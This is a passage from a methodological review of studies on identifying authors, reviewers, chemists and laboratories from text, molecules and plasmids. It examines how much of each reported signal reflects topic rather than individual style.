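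In the patching experiment, the pooled model ranked the passages correctly more than 75% of the time from layer 10 onwards, the patch-level model from layer 15, and the late-interaction model from layer 16. The study had predicted this kind of difference. When a model averages its token vectors, training adjusts all of them equally. The model must therefore gather the evidence about the author into a form that survives averaging, and it does this early. Late interaction adjusts only the tokens that matched best, so the model can refine them until the last layers.

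However, the patching procedure as described should not produce these results. Each layer of ModernBERT computes its vectors from those of the previous layer, so replacing all the vectors at one layer makes everything after it identical to the run on the positive. The late-interaction model should therefore recover the correct ranking whichever layer the researchers patch, yet it did worse than chance when they patched layers 3 to 12. The pooled variant also reads earlier layers directly, so it should recover best when the patch comes early, but it did the opposite. Perhaps the patch replaced only some of the vectors, or the code differed from the description. Until this is resolved, the layer numbers are weak evidence about where a model uses style, though the failure rates and probing results don't depend on them.

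The scoring comparison is probably the most useful result for a probe on SciBERT. The usual probe reads one vector per paper, and the model that compressed each passage into one vector did far worse at finding authors. If such a probe fails, the individual word vectors may still contain an author signal.

### Abstracts rewritten without author information

Rewriting can keep a paper's content fixed without a second author who has written on the same topic. Popp, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (October 2026). They wanted a language model to imitate individual scientists and needed a way to measure its success.

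They collected 1,232 machine learning and AI papers by 203 first authors. All the papers date from 2022 or earlier, so that the original abstracts were written by people. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, condensed each paper into bullet points on its context, methods, results and conclusion. The same model then wrote a new abstract from this outline, without any information about the author.

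Popp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the original abstracts to identify authors. For each new abstract, their classifier found the three known abstracts with the most similar vectors and chose the author by majority. They tested it on one held-out paper per author. In some tests, they also had the language model imitate the target author, after fine-tuning it on the task and giving it three of that author's abstracts as examples.

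| Content | Wording | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|---|
| Target author's paper | original | 53.2% |
| Target author's paper | imitation of the target author | 49.8% |
| Target author's paper | no author information | 31.0% |
| Another author's paper | imitation of the target author | 0.3% |
| Another author's paper | no author information | 0.0% |
| Random guess | – | 0.5% |

Popp and colleagues warn that neither the 31.0% nor the remaining 22.2 points isolates content or style, so the first figure can't be attributed to content alone or the second to style alone.

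The 31.0% may include some style. The outline comes from the author's own text, so it can preserve coined terms, favourite technical words and the order of the argument. It also keeps the author's framing, such as the choice of main contribution, although framing counts as content in a rewriting test.

The same figure may also understate what content can reveal. The classifier was trained on abstracts written by people, while the rewritten ones all share the language model's style, which may make them look unlike any author's work. When Popp and colleagues showed the language model three of the author's abstracts and asked it to imitate them, without fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy fell to 28.1%. The outlines were the same, so the content can't explain the drop. They suspect that the longer instructions made the language model's style even more generic.

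The 22.2 points include the effects of this generic style and of any content lost in the process. An outline might leave out the name of a dataset that only one of the 203 authors used. But the gap can also understate the style signal, because topic and style are partly redundant. For Ito and Weber, removing the style cue wouldn't lower accuracy if the topic remained.

The fine-tuned imitation recovers 18.8 of the 22.2 points, so three sample abstracts seem to restore most of what the rewriting removed. The gain could come from style, but the model may also have copied subject terms from the samples or learned to write more like people in general. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the last possibility. They could have tested for it by giving the model samples by a different author, which should remove only the gain specific to the right author.

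Imitating the target author's style in other authors' papers almost never led the classifier to choose the target author, which shows how strongly it relies on content. The classifier may still use style, but in these papers style would have to outweigh content that points to the real author. The imitation may also have worked poorly on unfamiliar topics.

The pattern was similar for 328 authors absent from the training data of both the classifier and the language model. Given three known abstracts per author, the classifier identified 41.5% of them from original abstracts and 22.9% from rewritten ones. In both groups, the classifier kept somewhat more than half of its original accuracy after the rewriting. It therefore relies on content even for authors whose topics it had not learned in training.

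A fairer version of this test would also train the author probe on rewritten abstracts. The training and test abstracts would then share the language model's style, and the score would better estimate how well authors can be identified from content and framing alone.

### Country of affiliation

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, used SciBERT to compare papers by the country of their authors' institutions. They studied 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. For each paper, they averaged SciBERT's token vectors for the title and abstract. They then computed this average vector's mean cosine similarity to the vectors of all papers from the same field and year whose authors all worked in the United States.

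The mean similarity was 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Having a co-author in an English-speaking country raised it by only 0.003, or a tenth of a standard deviation, after adjustment for country, field, journal, year and number of authors. If the scores were normally distributed, a classifier using only this similarity to detect such co-authors would have an AUROC of about 0.53.

SciBERT's vectors may contain more information about country than this result suggests. Filimonovic and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length, so averaging a paper's similarities to all the American papers is the same as comparing it with the average American vector. This works like a linear probe whose weights haven't been trained. The average vector mostly reflects what all abstracts in a field have in common, while a probe would be trained to find the direction in which countries differ.

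The comparison also does not fully control for topic. In the life sciences, similarity to American papers fell in 2023. Filimonovic and colleagues think this was probably because COVID-19 research declined. With medicine excluded, similarity rose. They conclude that their measure captures topic as well as language. So a shift in subject matter was enough to move the average for a whole group of fields, even though they had matched every paper by field and year. Their adjustment for journal is a tighter control, but a single journal can still cover many topics.

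They also found that papers with vocabulary typical of AI assistance became more similar to the American papers after ChatGPT appeared. Relative to other papers, their similarity rose by 0.002 by 2023 and 0.004 by 2024, about as much as an English-speaking co-author adds. An author probe trained on older papers and tested on newer ones may therefore fail because the author's writing tools have changed.

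A national signal in scientific English is likely to be subtle. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) notes that published scientists tend to write English well, so their first language shows in small preferences rather than obvious errors. It cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on language learners' essays did poorly on computational linguistics papers.

### The missing probe

None of these studies trained a probe on a literature-trained model to identify authors or institutions with topic held fixed. Searches of preprints found no such probe either, though one may exist in journals or elsewhere.

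For institutions, the closest test is in *OAG-BERT* (2021), where SciBERT and OAG-BERT, another language model for academic text, had to infer a paper's affiliation from its abstract. The test used the models' own predictions, not a probe, and the abstract also gave them the topic. Affiliation was harder to infer than field or venue. The paper attributes this to large universities having researchers who work on many unrelated subjects, and to the names of companies and institutes often not revealing their speciality. This explanation assumes that a model infers the institution from the subject, so even a high score would not have been evidence of an institution signal.

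HALvest-Contrastive would be a good start for the missing experiment. Researchers could run SciBERT on its passages without further training, choose negatives that are as close in topic as the positives, and test whether a probe can still identify the authors. HAL also records each author's affiliations. To test for an institution signal, they could draw positives from different authors at the same institution, so that neither an individual's style nor a shared topic would reveal the institution.

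## Language models that name the authors of anonymous papers

Many journals and conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Computer scientists have tested how well this protects authors' anonymity by having models name them. In these tests, the model may use any clue, including topic. But some recent papers also claim that the models detect something beyond topic, and testing that claim requires the same controls as an author probe.

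### Text and bibliography

Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a classifier on papers from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Their largest test had 2,070 candidate authors with about 100 papers each. DistilBERT processed the text, and a second network processed the bibliography, which they reduced to a count of how often each surname appeared among the cited authors. They counted an answer as correct if it named any of the paper's authors.

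| Information used | Papers attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| First 512 words | 49.7% |
| Cited surnames, without self-citations | 43.3% |
| Cited surnames | 54.3% |
| First 512 words and cited surnames | 60.5% |
| Full text | 70.0% |
| Full text and cited surnames | 73.4% |

Self-citations are an obvious clue, and removing them lowered accuracy by 11 points. But the surnames of other cited people were enough to identify an author of 43% of the papers, where a random guess would almost never be right. A paper's citations depend largely on its subject, so those surnames probably describe a narrow topic. Adding them to the full text raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the two sources are largely redundant.

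Bauersfeld and colleagues did not control for topic. They split each author's papers at random, so papers from the same project could end up in both the training and test sets. Their way of handling shared names probably made topic even more useful for identifying authors. They grouped the abstracts under each name by meaning and discarded names with more than one group, assuming that several people shared them. But this also removed individual authors who work on unrelated subjects. The 73% therefore measures how easily specialised, prolific authors can be identified by any means, and can't be read as an author signal.

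### Five candidates from the same specialty

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tried to make topic less useful for identifying authors. They gave a language model a paper's title, its abstract and five names, usually including the paper's last-listed author, and had the model rank the names. The model received no samples of the candidates' work, so it could only use what it had learned about them in training.

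The papers dated from 2024 and 2025, while the documented training data of both models ended in 2023. Gloire and Mitra also removed papers with an earlier preprint on arXiv. They manually checked 200 of the remaining papers and found an earlier public version for only 0.5%, so the models had probably not memorised the papers themselves.

The researchers chose the four wrong candidates in three ways. Random candidates could come from any field. For the first set of specialists, the researchers searched for related papers on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and picked candidates from those papers' authors. For the second set, they used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of papers and authors. The table shows how often the first choice was correct.

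| Who ranked the names | Other candidates | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | random | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | specialists from Semantic Scholar | 42.3% |
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | specialists from Semantic Scholar | 40.4% |
| Llama 3-70B | specialists from OpenAlex | 37.0% |
| Graduate researchers | specialists | 11.0% |
| Random guess | any | 20.0% |

Qwen2.5 beat guessing by 48.5 points when the candidate authors were chosen at random but by only 22.3 points when they were specialists, so broad topic accounted for more than half of its advantage.

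### Whether anything beyond topic remains

Gloire and Mitra conclude that an authorship signal persists even when the candidates work on similar topics. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of the signal, which includes "domain focus" as well as how researchers formulate problems and choose methods. In one of their examples, two researchers both study classification, but one emphasises robustness and the other efficiency, which most people would call a difference in topic. Their result doesn't establish that any author signal remains once the topic is known.

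A little leftover topic signal would be enough to explain the scores. Suppose that in 28% of the lists, the true author is the only candidate known for the paper's narrow subject, and that the model guesses on the rest, with a 20% chance of being right. It would then be right in 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 42% of cases, which is what Qwen2.5 scored. It seems plausible that this many lists are imperfect, because a candidate could qualify by having co-authored a single related paper, perhaps as a side project or as the team's statistician.

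Two of their other results fit this explanation. Llama 3 did worse with the OpenAlex candidates, which Gloire and Mitra believe were closer in topic, although they inferred this mainly from the lower scores. Shortlists of the top-ranked names whose confidence scores together reached one half included the true author for about 66% of medical papers and 58% of computer science papers. Gloire and Mitra suggest that medicine's subfields may be further apart, which would make its candidates easier to separate by topic.

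They also say the signal persists without stylistic cues, but the models read the abstracts in their original wording. Style could explain some of the remaining signal, though probably not much in such short texts.

The names themselves might also help the model. The true author was usually listed last, the position held in many fields by the head of the laboratory, while the other candidates may have held any position on their papers. A model could therefore do better than 20% by choosing the most prominent name. Gloire and Mitra found little difference between using the paper's most published author as the target and using its least published, with the shortlists containing the target in about 54% and 52% of cases. But the shortlists had about two names on average, so a random one would contain the target 40% of the time. Giving the model the five names without the abstract would be a simple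 way to check whether the names help.

They could have tested directly for finer topic differences by ranking the candidates on how similar their earlier papers were to the abstract. If this topic-only baseline also scored about 42%, there would be no evidence that the language models used anything beyond topic. They could also have chosen candidates whose topics matched more and more closely. Accuracy should then level off above 20% if there is a real author signal, but keep falling toward 20% if the models rely only on leftover topic differences.

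### People who did worse than guessing

Gloire and Mitra describe the best model as almost four times as accurate as people. This comparison is misleading because their participants were right 11% of the time, less than the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers each judged five machine learning papers and ranked the true author last in 39% of cases, about twice as often as chance. If the 100 judgements were independent, guessing would produce 11 or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time.

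Random guessing should score about 20%, so something probably steered the participants away from the right answer. They may have preferred famous names, and the true authors may have been less famous than the other candidates. If everyone judged the same five papers, one or two misleading lists could also have lowered the average considerably. A scoring error is also possible. Random guessing is a better baseline than the participants' score, and the best model was about twice as accurate as guessing.

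### When topic points to the wrong author

Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) used a stricter control in *AIDBench*, on Guardian articles by 13 writers. They asked language models whether two articles had the same author. Pairs by the same author were always on different topics and pairs by different authors always shared a topic, so a model that relied on topic would tend to be wrong.

They concluded that the models did worse than guessing when same-author pairs were rare. They based this on precision, the share of "same author" answers that were correct, which falls automatically as same-author pairs become rarer. The table instead shows how often each model answered "same author" for same-author pairs and for different-author pairs. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the average precision and recall on sets with 100 pairs of each kind.

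| Model | "Same author" for pairs by one author | "Same author" for pairs by two authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (OpenAI) | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (Alibaba) | 45% | 35% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 41% | 44% |
| Baichuan2-turbo (Baichuan) | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 5% | 6% |

GPT-4-turbo must have used something other than the broad topic, since topic could only mislead it. The other models did little or no better than chance. GPT-4-turbo may have memorised some of the articles with their bylines, because the articles were public and the collection dates from 2013 or earlier. Wen and colleagues also collected 24,095 machine learning papers by 1,500 authors, but didn't match them by topic.

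### Naming authors without a list

Gloire and Mitra first let their models name authors freely, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Newer models do much better. Desai and colleagues gave five newer models the full text of 120 language-processing papers from October 2026, without a list of candidate authors or internet access. They removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements and bibliographies but kept the citations in the running text. An answer counted as correct if it named any of a paper's authors.

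The table gives the percentage of papers for which each model did this. Its last three columns separate the papers by their label from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Model | All 120 papers | Human (34) | Mixed (56) | AI (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 46.2 | 84.8 | 41.1 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 34.7 | 72.7 | 25.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 31.7 | 64.7 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
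| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 22.5 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 7.6 | 17.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

Self-citations helped but don't explain most of these results, since only 18 of the 120 papers cited the authors' own work. Opus 5.5 named an author for 61% of those 18 papers and 30% of the others. Citations of other people's work may also have helped, since Bauersfeld and colleagues found the surnames in a bibliography very informative.

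### Asking only who works on the topic

Desai and colleagues ran their topic-only test on the 34 papers with the "human" label. They asked Opus 5.5 to name one senior and one early-career researcher who work on a paper's problem, and explained that they were not asking who wrote the paper. When they gave the model the full text, they asked for the most likely senior and junior authors instead.

| Opus 5.5 received | Senior name correct | Either name correct | 95% confidence interval for either name |
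|---|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 9% | 12% | 5–27% |
| Title and abstract | 41% | 53% | 37–69% |
| Full text | 65% | 76% | 60–88% |

The three results for either name correspond to 4, 18 and 26 papers, so the intervals are wide. The intervals for the abstract and the full text overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the results differ, because both come from the same papers. The model got eight more papers right from the full text than from the abstract. A paired test would find this difference significant at the 5% level only if no more than two papers were right from the abstract but wrong from the full text, and Desai and colleagues don't report that number. The 34 papers were the ones whose authors were easiest for the models to name, so the percentages may not apply to other papers.

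Desai and colleagues conclude that naming a paper's authors requires the full text, not just the topic. But keywords describe a topic only roughly, whereas an abstract states the specific problem, method and findings. When the model was given the abstract and asked only who works on the problem, it still named an author for more than two thirds as many papers as it did from the full text.

The abstract is an imperfect topic-only baseline, however, because it also contains the authors' wording and framing of the problem. Topic could therefore contribute well over 12% but less than 53%. A better baseline would be someone else's short description of the exact problem, without the paper's own phrases or its account of why the work matters. Researchers should also ask the same question about every input.

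### Peer reviews

A peer review takes its topic from the paper under review, and many people could have reviewed that paper, so topic should be a weaker guide to a reviewer than to an author. Desai and colleagues tested this on 789 reviews that open-review journals had published and that Pangram didn't label as AI-written. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 2.0% of cases when given only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and in 28.4% when given the review itself.

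The reviewed paper's topic therefore explains little of the model's success at naming reviewers. But a review contains clues to the reviewer's identity besides writing style. Reviewers may recommend their own papers, mention their specialty or object to a method they have criticised before. Across all 1,559 published reviews in the dataset, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest.

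The largest test used 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews, and Opus 5.5 for 48.8%. The ethics approval for these reviews didn't cover further experiments such as a topic-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much the reviewers' specialities contributed to these results.

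Conference papers usually have several reviewers, whose reviews would allow a close comparison between writers on the same topic. Two reviews of the same paper share its subject, method and dataset, so a model or probe that matched each review to others by the same person could not rely on the paper's topic. It could still use the reviewers' own interests, which affect what they criticise.

### Paraphrased papers and reviews

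Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to disguise the author's style and preserve the meaning. The table gives accuracy on texts without an "AI" label, averaged over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 43% | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Published reviews | 36% | 25% | 39% | 25% |
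| Private reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |

The models kept most of their accuracy on the rewritten papers, so they can usually name an author from content alone. That content includes the authors' framing as well as the topic, as it did in the abstracts regenerated from outlines. For papers, it presumably also includes the citations. Accuracy fell less than it did for those abstracts, perhaps because a full paper preserves more detail.

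The models' accuracy on private reviews fell by more than half. The topic was less informative for these reviews, so the models may have relied more on wording. But only six people wrote the 398 reviews, so a few distinctive writers could have caused much of the drop. Rewriting may also have removed some of the content, such as a reviewer's characteristic way of making a technical objection.

Opus 5.5 named an author for 73% of the papers that Pangram labelled human but only 10% of those it labelled AI. This gap probably comes mostly from differences between the papers or their authors, rather than from Opus relying on human style, because rewriting papers with an AI lowered Opus's accuracy by only about three points. For example, well-known researchers may be less likely to let an AI write their papers.

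The models' explanations also suggest that they rely on content. In a sample of 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned references to earlier work or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the general format of a review. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the name.

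### Familiar names

To name someone without a list, a model must already have information about that person. Desai and colleagues measured this by giving the model only a name, asking it twice to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3, and averaging the two ratings. For papers, they used the rating of the best-known author. The next table shows how often Opus 5.5 named the right person when this average was below 1.5 and when it was 1.5 or higher.

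| Texts | Less familiar | More familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 18% (3 of 17) | 38% (38 of 101) |
| Published reviews | 2.5% (22 of 890) | 29% (161 of 547) |

On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 never named reviewers it rated 0 and was right 76% of the time for those it rated 3. Its accuracy also correlated with how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public text collection (0.31), more than with the reviewer's number of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11). The amount of text about a person seems to matter more than their academic output, though none of these correlations is strong.

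The pattern fits an author signal in the sense of knowledge about a named person, but the model may have learned how someone writes or only what they work on. Default guesses could also produce part of the effect. A model that always named the best-known person in a specialty would be right more often about famous authors without recognising anything about them in the text. Such guesses are especially likely to be right for papers, because naming any co-author counts as correct and senior scientists put their names on many papers.

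Familiarity could also help test an author probe, even though the probe learns the names from its own training labels. Suppose a probe on SciBERT recognised authors more reliably when SciBERT's training data included their earlier papers. If the other authors were equally specialised and worked on the same topics, general knowledge of those topics should help the probe about equally in both groups. The difference would then suggest that SciBERT had learned something from the first group's papers.

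## Chemists recognised from molecules and laboratories from plasmids

Classifiers can also recognise scientists from objects that contain no prose, such as drug-like molecules and engineered DNA. Topic can explain this, although writing style can't. Chemists often work on the same few proteins for years, and laboratories reuse their own DNA parts, so a classifier may identify an object's maker by recognising the project it came from.

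### Naming the chemist

Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tried to recognise chemists from their molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins, taken largely from published papers. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners. They credited each molecule to every author on its paper and kept authors with more than 30 publications and 600 molecules. This left 1,815 people, whom they presumed to be mostly heads of research groups.

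They represented each molecule as a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros. The software looks at what lies within two bonds of each atom and sets one position in the list to 1 for every pattern it finds. A fingerprint records roughly which small fragments a molecule contains, much like a list of the words that appear in a text.

They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict the author from the fingerprint. They split the data so that molecules with the same scaffold, meaning the rings and the chains that connect them, without the side groups, were always on the same side of the split.

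The classifier's first choice was one of the paper's authors for 27% of the test molecules, and its top five choices included an author for 60%. A random guess would almost never be right. Adding the fingerprint reduced the log-loss from 7.53 to 3.66, or from 10.9 to 5.3 bits, so the fingerprint supplied about 5.6 bits of information about the author. This is a rough estimate of I(A;H), which includes any information about the author that comes from the topic.

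A scaffold split can also put nearly identical molecules from one paper on different sides, because replacing one carbon atom in a ring with nitrogen gives a new scaffold. Splitting by date doesn't solve this either. According to *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026), papers on a single series of related molecules often span a decade.

The classifier was right for 77% of T. Harrison's molecules but only 4% of W. Liu's and 7% of Y. Han's. Blevins and Quigley identified authors by surname and initials, so the more common names probably combine several people. The scoring was generous because naming any of the paper's authors counted as correct, so a molecule from a group with several prolific members had several right answers.

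### Style or research subject

Blevins and Quigley say the classifier detects "chemist style", in which they include preferred scaffolds, functional groups, reactions and families of target proteins. Target families are a research topic, and the other preferences partly depend on them. The most recognisable chemist was Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whom the classifier named for 75.5% of her molecules. Her examples are ring-shaped molecules made for the melanocortin receptors. Brian Blagg, at 68.1%, makes inhibitors of the protein Hsp90 that resemble the antibiotic novobiocin. Someone could probably guess either name from a short description of the chemist's project.

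Molecules may still carry an author signal in the narrow sense, because two groups that work on the same receptor may prefer different ring systems or reactions. A topic-matched contrast would compare molecules that different groups made for the same protein, but Blevins and Quigley didn't try this.

They argue that the classifier's success isn't simply due to chemists making similar molecules. They cite a plot of the distances between molecules' fingerprints, which looks much the same for pairs by the same author as for pairs by different authors. Both distributions peak at a distance of about 0.85 to 0.9, where 1 means no fragments in common. Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*, an essay on the company that Blevins and Quigley founded, emphasises this plot.

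But the typical distance between two molecules is a poor predictor of how well a classifier can identify their authors. Suppose Ito has made 600 molecules in ten series of 60. Only about 10% of the pairs come from the same series, so the two distributions would largely coincide even if the molecules within a series were almost identical. To recognise a molecule as Ito's, a classifier needs only a few similar ones in its training data, and each of Ito's molecules has 59 others in its series. The real plot does contain slightly more close pairs by the same author, which fits this explanation.

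### Predicting activity from the author

The second experiment was about whether authorship could stand in for chemistry. It had three steps:

1. The author classifier converts a molecule's fingerprint into 1,815 probabilities, one for each author.
2. A second classifier receives these probabilities and a code for a protein, but not the fingerprint.
3. It predicts whether the molecule is active against the protein, which here means that a concentration of one micromole per litre or less is enough for a standard effect, such as half inhibition.

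About a quarter of the molecule–protein pairs were active. Blevins and Quigley compared several versions of the second classifier on five random scaffold splits. Average precision, in the last column, is higher when active molecules rank near the top.

| Information about the molecule and protein | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
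| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The AUROCs of the last three versions had standard deviations of about 0.065 across splits, so the gap of 0.004 between the author probabilities and the fingerprint means little. The fingerprint had a somewhat clearer lead in average precision.

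Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can predict activity largely by inferring who made a molecule and which proteins that person works on. This is plausible because a chemist who has studied one receptor for years will have published many molecules active against it. A model could learn which authors go with which proteins and predict "active" whenever a molecule seems to come from a specialist, without learning anything about why molecules bind. However, the experiment doesn't show that the author probabilities predict activity in this way.

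### Structure inside the author probabilities

The second classifier receives 1,815 author probabilities computed from the fingerprint, not the fingerprint itself. To check how much structural information these probabilities contain, Blevins and Quigley trained linear probes to recover individual bits of a shorter, 512-bit fingerprint from them. The median AUROC was about 0.9. They take this as a sign that public data cover only a narrow range of chemistry, so that a molecule's structure can largely be inferred from which authors' molecules it resembles.

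A simpler reading is that the author probabilities are the fingerprint in another form. If the author classifier were linear, the logarithms of its probabilities would give up to 1,814 different weighted sums of the 2,048 bits, enough to work out most of the fragments. Decision trees don't preserve the information as directly, but the probes recovered much of it.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose Ito and Weber both make molecules for one protein, and every molecule has either core A or core B. The cores are equally common. Of the molecules with core A, 80% are active, against 20% of those with core B, no matter who made them. Ito makes a certain share of the A molecules, and Weber makes the same share of the B molecules. The table gives the AUROC for predicting activity:

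| Ito's share of core A | From the core | From predicted author probabilities | From the real author's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 51% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the two chemists make nearly the same molecules, so knowing the real name is almost useless. An ideal author classifier gives Ito a probability of 0.51 for core A and 0.49 for core B. That difference still identifies the core without error, so the activity model does as well with these probabilities as it would with the core itself. Author probabilities can therefore match the fingerprint even when authorship has almost nothing to do with activity.

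### The missing baselines

One remedy is to give the activity model the real authors' names. A name contains no hidden information about molecular structure, so the model's score would show how well authorship alone predicts activity. Owl Posting describes the experiment as if the model had received the author's name, which would have provided much stronger evidence.

A control like Hewitt and Liang's random word categories would also help. Researchers could randomly assign each scaffold to one of 1,815 invented authors, train the first classifier on those labels, and pass its probabilities to the activity model. If the AUROC was again about 0.65, the result would not depend on the real authors. For a topic-only baseline, researchers could train the first classifier to predict which protein family a molecule was made for. If the activity model did equally well with those probabilities, the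 authors' names would add no useful information beyond the research topic.

It's also unclear how well the protein alone predicts activity. The results table lists molecular weight together with the protein, but the appendix describes a model that uses only molecular weight.

Two details probably favour the author probabilities. The author classifier used 2,048-bit fingerprints, but the fingerprint model used only 1,024 bits, so more fragments had to share a bit in the shorter fingerprint. Blevins and Quigley also seem to have trained the author classifier once and then drawn new random splits for the activity model. If so, many of the activity model's test molecules were in the author classifier's training data, and their author probabilities may partly reflect memorised authors.

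The fingerprint model is also a fairly weak baseline. With an AUROC of 0.656, it had learned fairly little about activity, and a better model might use chemistry that the author probabilities don't preserve.

### A similar test on materials

There appears to be no direct replication on ChEMBL. The closest work is Jablonka's *Clever Materials* (2026), which uses five materials datasets. Jablonka predicted each material's authors, journal and year of publication from its chemical description, then estimated a property from these predictions alone. Both models were trained from scratch on each training set, so memorised authors couldn't help on the test materials.

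In identifying the most efficient 10% of perovskite solar cells, the predicted publication data gave an accuracy of 0.900 and the chemical description 0.899. For the most heat-resistant 10% of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, the publication data gave 0.901 and the chemical description 0.923. These accuracies are much less impressive than they look, because a model that predicts "no" for every material is right 90% of the time. The study's baseline assigned labels at random in the proportions of the training data, which gives an accuracy of only about 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). Jablonka cautions that the effect shrinks or disappears with other measures.

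The results for 2,119 entries on light-emitting molecules are better evidence. Using the predicted publication data to predict emission wavelength gave a smaller error than always guessing the mean, but a larger error than using the chemical description. Jablonka also tried the real publication data, which apparently did about as well as the predicted data, and hidden structure can't explain that result. But the entries were split randomly, so entries from one paper could be in both the training and test sets, and authors, journal and year together nearly identify a paper.

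For battery materials, the authors were somewhat recognisable, but the predicted publication data estimated capacity no better than the mean did, so a recognisable author doesn't always provide a useful shortcut.

### Keeping authors apart

Blevins and Quigley recommend author-disjoint splits, a kind of source-aware split that puts all of an author's molecules in either the training set or the test set. What a model has learned about the training authors' favourite proteins then no longer applies directly to the test molecules.

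Joint papers make this harder. If Ito has published with Weber, and Weber with a third chemist, all three have to stay on the same side of the split. The usual solution is to link all items that share a source and keep each connected group on one side. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of contradictory findings in biomedical abstracts, uses this method with links between articles. Among prolific chemists, chains of co-authors could easily connect most of the dataset into one group, leaving little to split.

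Splitting by paper is more practical. *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets* (2026) includes a source label for this purpose and recommends keeping all measurements from one article or patent together. Several papers may report measurements for the same drug and protein, so researchers should split the data before averaging the measurements. But a split by paper leaves the author's other papers in the training data, so it mainly prevents a model from recognising the individual paper.

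Blevins and Quigley proposed author-disjoint splits but reported no results for them. A lower score on new authors would be hard to interpret, because new authors also bring new chemistry. For example, Owl Posting describes a competition run by Blevins and Quigley's company that used 133 million molecules, assembled in bulk from combinations of building blocks and tested against three proteins. The winning model did no better than chance on molecules with entirely different building blocks and cores. No chemist had designed these molecules one by one, so the failure can be explained without an author shortcut. Testing on data from other laboratories, which *Predicting Activity Cliffs* regards as the strictest check, has the same drawback, because the proteins and the chemistry change along with the laboratory.

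An author probe can't use an author-disjoint split, because it would have no training examples of the authors in the test set. It needs a split by paper, or better by project, together with a control for topic. An author-disjoint split works well for an institution probe. The probe can train on some of an institution's chemists and be tested on others, so it can't succeed by recognising individuals.

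The company, Leash Bio, is building a proprietary dataset for machine learning, so its founders have a commercial interest in showing that public data are flawed. They have released their code and processed data, and others could run most of the missing baselines without new experiments.

### Recognising laboratories from plasmids

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into cells. If someone released a dangerous engineered organism, investigators would want to know which laboratory had designed its DNA. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition to develop methods for identifying that laboratory. The data comprised about 81,800 plasmids that 3,751 laboratories had deposited in the Addgene repository. The organisers pooled laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into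 one category, which left 1,314 possible answers.

The table compares the winning entries with earlier methods:

| Method | Correct laboratory ranked first | Correct laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BLAST, earlier versions | about 65% | about 75% |
| Recurrent neural network | 70% | 85% |
| PlasmidHawk | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four winning entries combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

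BLAST is a standard program that searches for matching stretches of DNA. PlasmidHawk also works by matching fragments, without machine learning.

Many plasmids are modified copies of others, so a classifier could identify the laboratory by finding the original in its training data. To prevent this, the organisers used a data split from Alley and colleagues, who had traced which Addgene entries acknowledged DNA from other entries. All plasmids connected by these acknowledgements formed a lineage, and each lineage went entirely into the training, validation or test set. The same method would suit related chemical series.

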